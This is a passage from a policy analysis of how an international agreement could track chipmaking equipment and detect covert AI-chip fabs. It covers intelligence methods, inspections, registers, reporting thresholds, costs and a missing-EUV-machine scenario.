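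Even TSMC, with its experience and money, finds it difficult to build quickly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reported SemiAnalysis' view that TSMC would be unable to build enough capacity for at least two more years. A covert builder would have fewer suppliers, so 30 months may be too short.

The extra warning depends on inspectors noticing the upstream signs. They might well notice a missing EUV machine, but they probably wouldn't notice an order for vacuum pumps or a few boxes of wafers, so tracking those goods would rarely give them an extra year. They would also get no early warning of a fab finished before the agreement began.

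Construction might reveal the fab even if nobody tracked parts. Scher and colleagues call developing the ability to make chips "a lengthy and conspicuous process", and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build its AI infrastructure if the world had dismantled its existing chips and supply chain. However, a new chip plant looks much like a new display factory from above, so inspectors would still need a good reason to choose that building, such as a missing machine.

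### Keeping the machines in few countries

Tracking gets harder if more countries can make advanced chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" that governments should actively preserve. At a minimum, he wants them to let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept verification later. He thinks tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold, but only while production stays in a few plants. He also thinks governments would find it difficult to reverse the spread of production.

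Barnett also considers a new way of making chips that wouldn't need giant fabs. He thinks this is unlikely soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. He helped write the November agreement and bases his own plan on it, so his paper shouldn't count as independent support for it.

The obvious objection to this policy is that it would protect the countries and companies that already have the machines. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are already the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms. In June 2026, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight prices seen rising* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise its prices for 3 nanometre production by up to 15 per cent. A rule that kept out new competitors would make it easier to raise prices for customers everywhere.

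Countries without fabs would also have to trust the existing producers to keep selling to them. The November agreement offers them AI chips with a presumption of approval, which is a fair exchange as long as the supply is reliable. But the United States and China could limit production, and either could block another country from buying machines for making AI chips. A country that had accepted every inspection might reasonably object that it still couldn't build a fab.

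Barnett's minimum condition is fairer than a freeze on present ownership, because a newcomer could qualify by accepting inspections. Someone would still have to judge which countries were likely to comply, and that would probably be the exporting governments. Inspectors need a small number of large sites that they can enter, but the sites don't strictly have to be in the same few countries. An agreement could therefore let new members build shared fabs with inspectors present from the start. The danger is that a member might withdraw and keep its fab.

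Concentration also makes the whole system depend on Taiwan, which does most of the world's advanced packaging and whose status China disputes. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement for chips. This could get inspectors into TSMC's plants, but it wouldn't protect the plants from a war or a blockade, either of which would give other countries a strong reason to build their own.

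## Who would do the tracking, and the choices still to be made

Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, national intelligence agencies and an international body would share the tracking. The agencies are better at finding undeclared plants, while an international body is better at checking what governments and companies have declared. Its findings are also more likely to convince countries that distrust one another's intelligence agencies. Published designs rely on both but leave many practical choices open.

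### What intelligence agencies can see

Most published advice on finding hidden computing is about data centres, and some of it works less well for fabs.

| Method | Hidden data centre | Covert fab |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | A large building that could be a display factory |
| Human sources | A small staff, mostly with common skills | Hundreds of staff, some with rare skills |
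| Intercepted communications | Orders for chips and power equipment | Years of messages to suppliers and repairers |
| Financial records | Large payments, mostly for chips | Large payments for machines, and many small ones |
| Customs data | Imports of chips and servers | Imports of machines, parts and materials |
| Following specialists | Little, since many engineers can run one | Lithography experts who drop out of sight |

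Wasil and colleagues recommend infrared images and electricity records for finding data centres, because large numbers of chips use a lot of power and give off heat that is hard to hide. A small fab would be harder to find this way. If processing a wafer takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours, which is a rough guess, the example fab's average power use would be

12,000 × 3,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 4,100 kilowatts

Each of the 20 hidden sites in Scher and Thiergart's scenario has 5,000 H100s and would need about 7,000 kilowatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The example fab would therefore use less electricity than any one of the sites it could supply.

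Informants are more promising. Suppose each employee has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of telling an outsider about the plant, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* employees talks within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^*n*

That is about 10 per cent for a data centre with 50 employees and 63 per cent for a fab with 500. A state that threatened employees' families could make both figures much lower. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does by awarding them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties resulting from their information. They also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a determined government could stop employees from contacting anyone. Inspectors could hold these interviews only at declared plants, though engineers there may know which colleagues left without saying where they were going.

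In *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect agencies to watch rival countries' AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project. The same approach should work better for fabs, because fewer people know how to get a 5 nanometre process running. Agencies could also look for front companies and for industrial buildings that a state could convert.

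Wasil and colleagues list local chip manufacture as one way to evade customs checks on AI hardware, so good monitoring of chip imports would give a state more reason to build a covert fab. Customs data would also miss any machines and parts made in the same country as the fab.

Intelligence can be slow too. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty about five years after Russia started work on a banned missile. The example fab could be built and running in half that time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that intelligence is reliable enough to support an agreement by itself, partly because security practices change. They also point out that it isn't mutual, because a country with few satellites or spies would have to trust what another country told it.

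### What an international body could add

An intelligence agency can steal a company's stock records, but it has no power to require the company to keep them. An international body could require all owners of listed machines to declare them and all sellers to report their sales. Comparing the two sets of reports should produce fewer false alarms for machines with serial numbers than it does for chemicals.

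The body could also send inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. Inspectors could also sample chips partway through production.

How much notice inspectors should give depends on what they are looking for. The IAEA's ordinary agreements allow 24 hours' notice for routine inspections, and the Additional Protocol cuts this to two hours or less. Nobody could remove a 180-ton EUV machine in 24 hours without leaving obvious traces. But an employee could carry a set of photomasks out of the building in a few minutes, so even two hours might be too long if inspectors wanted to know what a fab was printing.

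Other countries may accept an inspector's published finding when they wouldn't accept a rival's intelligence. But governments can still disregard it. The IAEA rightly doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges, and the American government went to war anyway.

The body's main weakness is that it mostly sees what states declare. Harack and colleagues observe that it is much easier to verify that something exists than that it doesn't. Inspectors could confirm the 15 lithography machines at a declared fab in an afternoon, but visiting declared fabs would never prove that a country had no other machines.

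One alternative is an organisation that certifies national governments' inspection systems instead of visiting individual sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contrasts this model, which is used in civil aviation, with the IAEA's. Certification might suit rules for private AI companies, but it would be of little use against a covert fab, because the government with the certified inspectors would probably be the one hiding the fab.

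### Passing on a tip

The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, by Baker's count. It investigated Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq was a special case because inspectors had wider powers there after the Gulf War. The agency's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four. An international body looking for covert fabs would probably depend on tips just as heavily.

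In the simplest arrangement, an agency tells the body about a suspicious building. The body compares the tip with declarations, supplier reports and commercial satellite images, asks the government for an explanation and then requests a visit. The visit is the hardest step under the IAEA's ordinary agreements. Officials generally consider a special inspection appropriate only when they already have credible evidence of a violation, and the IAEA rarely carries one out.

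An agency that wants to protect its source may leave out the details that would make a tip convincing. If it reports that a lithography machine left Building 4 on a particular night, the government can look for the informant by checking who was on shift. But inspectors will hardly know where to start if they are told only that "a machine may have moved". Random inspections would help to hide the source, because a fab that regularly receives surprise visits can't tell which one followed a tip. They wouldn't hide the source of a tip about an undeclared building, which inspectors would normally never visit.

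Bias in tips from intelligence agencies is harder to deal with. Agencies spend most of their effort on rivals and may keep quiet about an ally, so a body that relied on them would investigate some countries far more than others. The accused government can also dismiss a tip as disinformation. It seems best to use tips only to choose where to look, and to base any finding on evidence that inspectors collected themselves.

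Governments also choose when to share what they know. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's suspected reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Iran declared a secret enrichment plant shortly before Western countries announced it, reportedly because it had learned that they knew. An agreement on fabs would need to settle in advance whether such a late declaration still counts as a violation.

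The body should probably not share information freely with intelligence agencies in return. If companies thought it passed their declarations to foreign agencies, they would declare as little as they could.

### The published designs

Baker sketches the most complete system. He says it is meant to show that inspectors could do the job mainly with methods that have nuclear precedents, and that it is not a policy suggestion.

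| Place | Measures in Baker's sketch |
|---|---|
| Key suppliers | Declarations of machines and monitoring of sales; perhaps cameras and monitored gates |
| Transport | Cameras, satellite positioning and guarded vehicles |
| Fabs | Declarations, searches for undeclared machines, checks for secret rooms, monitored gates, production meters |
| Scrapping sites | Inspectors or cameras that watch the destruction |
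| Anywhere else | Satellites, informants and challenge inspections |

A monitored gate is a site exit where inspectors stay permanently and check what leaves. This would be practical at ASML, which in 2025 sold about six lithography machines a week, fewer than one of them EUV.

The measures at declared fabs would catch an operator who under-reported output or hid an extra machine. Baker relies on three measures to detect an undeclared fab: satellites and spies to spot its construction, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. These three depend more than the others on tips and on an accurate list of goods.

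Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such a list, in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** EUV machines and their key optics and lasers, chip design software, and tools for ion implantation, annealing and measurement.
- **Tier 2:** EUV masks, blanks and pellicles, specialty photoresists, very pure process gases, and parts made from quartz or silicon carbide.
- **Tier 3:** equipment for advanced packaging and for making HBM.

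An oversight body would collect declarations, audit suppliers and keep the register. If it found an undeclared transfer or a mismatched inventory, it could cut the offender off from listed goods, and governments could add export controls and joint sanctions.

The list omits immersion DUV machines, which is a large gap. It includes lasers from Cymer, so inspectors might track the laser in an immersion machine but not the machine itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues present their list as incomplete, so they could easily correct this. Some of the items they name would be hard to track, because people can copy design software and makers of ordinary chips also buy gases such as tungsten hexafluoride.

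They apply the same duties and penalties to all three tiers, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the duties for chemicals with large civilian markets. Punishing every mismatched inventory would also be harsh, because honest governments' chemical declarations often disagree. They also cite American conflict-mineral reporting as a useful precedent, even though it has a poor record of tracing minerals.

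Aarne and Petrie's register would record the fab and production line where each machine belongs. Recording the line would help at sites like SMIC's, where neighbouring fabs may share equipment. Inspectors would check a random selection of machines, but this would not be enough if only one was missing. The register is part of a larger plan to fit AI chips with a secure processor that could prove how owners used the chips. That plan would fail if a state could make chips without the processor.

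Two broader reports give production less attention. Harack and colleagues want states to expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and think a single state or a small group could begin. They warn that secret production would make any count based on known chips misleading. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need only a few companies to cooperate. The Board calls for secure supply chains to stop people from smuggling or tampering with chips, but doesn't discuss chipmaking machines or materials. Its members write as independent scientists, not on behalf of the UN.

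### Which goods, and how much of them

The shortest useful list would contain only EUV machines, about 370 by the end of 2026. Inspectors could start quickly and few companies would object, but a state that copied SMIC's method would escape tracking completely.

A list like the one from Al Ramiah and colleagues would make that harder, but it would also produce reports about thousands of ordinary buyers. The additional flags might help if analysts combined them, though an innocent factory can easily raise several at once, as with the flags for cleanroom equipment.

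A middle option would cover EUV and immersion machines, their lasers and main optics, EUV resist and EUV mask blanks. It would include about 1,300 to 2,200 complete machines worldwide, plus the parts and deliveries. A few suppliers would file most of the reports. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. The middle option seems the best of the three, mainly because immersion machines are too important to leave out.

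The natural reporting threshold for machines is one, so that every machine would be reported. Aarne and Petrie argue for a low registration threshold for AI chips because a register costs little and makes it easier to add stricter rules later, and the same reasoning applies to machines.

A reporting threshold for materials would spare small buyers, but a covert fab could evade it by splitting its orders. If suppliers had to report only sales above 50 litres a month, five front companies could buy 46 litres each of the example fab's 230 litres of immersion photoresist without anyone filing a report. A yearly total for each buyer wouldn't help if nobody knew that the five companies were connected. EUV resist has so few buyers that it would need no threshold. Most other materials would generate too many reports to be worth collecting.

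### Machines already in use

An agreement could register only new machines. This would be the easiest rule to negotiate, but it would exempt several hundred existing EUV machines and the roughly 340 immersion machines already in China, which are more than enough for a covert fab.

The alternative is a census. Aarne and Petrie propose one for AI chips, starting from the makers' sales records. They expect it to find most chips fairly easily, but not to prove that a government has no secret data centre, because the government could pressure companies to falsify their records. A census of lithography machines should do better, because ASML has serviced many of them for years and could compare its own records with the owners' declarations. Old machines that changed owners after a bankruptcy would be the hardest to trace.

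An amnesty might persuade owners to declare some of the undeclared machines. They would have, say, six months to declare any machine without explaining how they got it. This would reward smugglers and annoy companies that followed the export rules, but it would still be worth offering because inspectors can visit a smuggled machine once its owner has declared it. After the deadline, possessing an undeclared machine would itself be a violation.

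Spare parts are harder to track because an owner could declare only half of its spare lasers without anyone noticing. The agreement could start counting each part when it first replaces a worn one.

### Who holds the records

National governments could keep the full records and send the international body only totals. Companies would probably prefer this, since they already give their governments much of the information. But a government building a covert fab would then control the records that could expose it.

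A central register avoids that problem and lets the body compare sellers' reports with buyers', but it also creates a valuable target for spies. Chipmakers would probably worry more about revealing their recipes, their customers and how busy each machine is than about revealing where the machines are, since large commercial fabs are hard to miss. Baker notes that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

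Cryptography could protect some of this information. Harack and colleagues propose that data centres publish cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but if the owner later reveals the data, anyone can check that it matches. A fab could do the same with its production logs by sending the tracking body one code a day. If inspectors became suspicious a year later, the fab would have to show them the original log, because a rewritten one wouldn't match the code. The method wouldn't detect a log that was false from the start, so inspectors would still need to compare some logs with deliveries and meter readings.

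The tracking body could reasonably hold serial numbers, owners and addresses, while fabs kept the detailed logs under such codes. Inspectors could see the masks and recipes on site, under supervision, without taking copies.

### Changing the list

China and the United States would both want a veto, which could keep gaps in the list open. But if a majority can add items, a country that makes its own equipment may ignore the new rule. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that no mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from producing AI chips above an agreed threshold, so members would have to keep renegotiating.

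Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update computing thresholds without full parliamentary approval. A body for chipmaking equipment could similarly update technical details, such as the precision at which a lithography machine falls under the rules. Its members would still have to agree to add new types of goods.

In urgent cases, experts could add an item provisionally for a year, after which it would drop off the list unless members confirmed it. This would have helped with the NXT:1980i, which Chinese companies bought in large numbers while governments argued about the rules. But toolmakers would spend the year unsure whether they could keep selling a product, and they would lobby hard against provisional listing.

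### Countries outside the agreement

Belfield proposes that states without an internationally certified system for regulating AI should not be allowed to import advanced AI chips. Members could apply the same rule to listed machines and parts. The rule would give other countries a reason to join and would work well against those that depend on imports.

A strict ban could also create a market for uncontrolled suppliers. The agreement could instead let outsiders buy a machine if they accepted inspections of the fab that used it. Inspectors would learn less about the country as a whole but would know where the machine was. This arrangement might suit a government that objected to the treaty for reasons unrelated to chips.

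Neither rule would do much about a non-member that made its own lithography machines. If China stayed outside, tracking would rely on export controls and intelligence, much as it does today. Nearly all the designs implicitly assume that both China and the United States take part.

### Who pays

The inspections would be cheap compared with the size of the industry. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. If the register covered 150 sites and inspectors visited each twice a year, they would make 300 visits, about a tenth of the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA carries out annually. At a guess of €50,000 a visit, this would cost €15 million a year, or 0.13 per cent of ASML's EUV sales in 2025. Permanent staff at monitored gates would cost more, as would the intelligence agencies' work, which governments would pay for separately.

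A levy on machine sales could pay for the visits, but the body's income would fall in a bad year for the industry, and it would benefit from every new machine it had to monitor. Contributions from member states would avoid both problems, though a large member could withhold its share after an unwelcome finding. Under either arrangement, a reserve covering two or three years of spending would protect the body from a loss of income. Poorer members might also need help with customs records and inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest international funding for a similar problem with chip tracking.

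### A missing machine, from alarm to inspection

If the agreement covered EUV machines and each had a tamper-resistant exposure counter, the register's staff would probably be the first to notice when a counter at a declared fab stopped reporting. Without counters, the first person to notice a problem might be an ASML technician on a service visit or an inspector on the yearly round.

On Tuesday the staff ask the fab and ASML what happened. There are many innocent explanations, and most leave evidence that someone can check:

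| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Power cut or network fault | Other counters at the fab stopped too |
| Repair or upgrade | ASML has a work order |
| Move to another fab | A haulier and the new site have records |
| Sale or bankruptcy | A buyer or administrator can show the machine |
| Scrapping | The numbered modules are still there, or inspectors saw their destruction |
| Clerical error | The machine is present under a mistyped number |

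If one in 20 machines stopped reporting each year for an innocent reason, a register of 370 machines would lead to 18 or 19 false alarms. A small office could handle these, mostly by telephone.

Suppose the fab hasn't given a convincing answer by the end of the week. The body then gives the government seven days to answer. It also checks the serial number against customs records and recent parts orders, and asks members whether their intelligence agencies know anything. The government replies that the owner scrapped the machine. Even a false explanation can help investigators, as when Iran told the IAEA that nothing had happened at a suspected site and satellite images contradicted it.

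In the third week, inspectors visit the declared site with 24 hours' notice. They should have an automatic right to do this, without a vote, because a machine missing from its declared location is already a specific discrepancy. They look at the empty floor, interview technicians and ask to see the light source, mirrors and wafer stages. If the parts are there and the numbers match, the inspectors correct the register and warn the owner to report scrapping in advance next time.

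If the parts are missing too, the case becomes serious. Thieves might have taken the machine without the government's knowledge, though that is unlikely for something so large. Baker suggests strict security rules along the supply chain, which would make theft a less believable excuse. The body reports to all members about a month after the alarm.

Members then have to decide on consequences. Automatic sanctions would be quick and harder for a powerful country to block, but they could punish a state for a badly run bankruptcy. If members had to vote first, the accused government's allies could delay the decision for months. One compromise is to automatically suspend servicing and deliveries of spare parts and resist to that fab, but require a vote for sanctions against the country. Inspectors would see less of the fab once servicing stopped, so they would need to stay on site during the suspension.

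Intelligence agencies would look for the missing machine by searching for buildings with heavy foundations and for lithography engineers who had recently disappeared from their jobs. If they named a likely site, the body would need a challenge inspection. Members could reverse the usual procedure so that the inspection went ahead unless a majority voted to stop it. A government that refused entry would face the wider sanctions.

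There should be enough time for this if the alarm goes off soon after the machine leaves, because in the timeline used earlier, a machine arrives about 15 months before a new fab finishes its first chips. A fab that lacked only its lithography machine would need less time, though it would still have to install the machine and run trials.

If nobody found the machine, members would have to plan for the possibility that it was running. In a large enough fab, it could print up to 720,000 working processors in six months if used at full capacity. Members might restrict the country's purchases of HBM and listed parts for years without ever learning whether the machine was in a covert fab or sitting unused in a warehouse.
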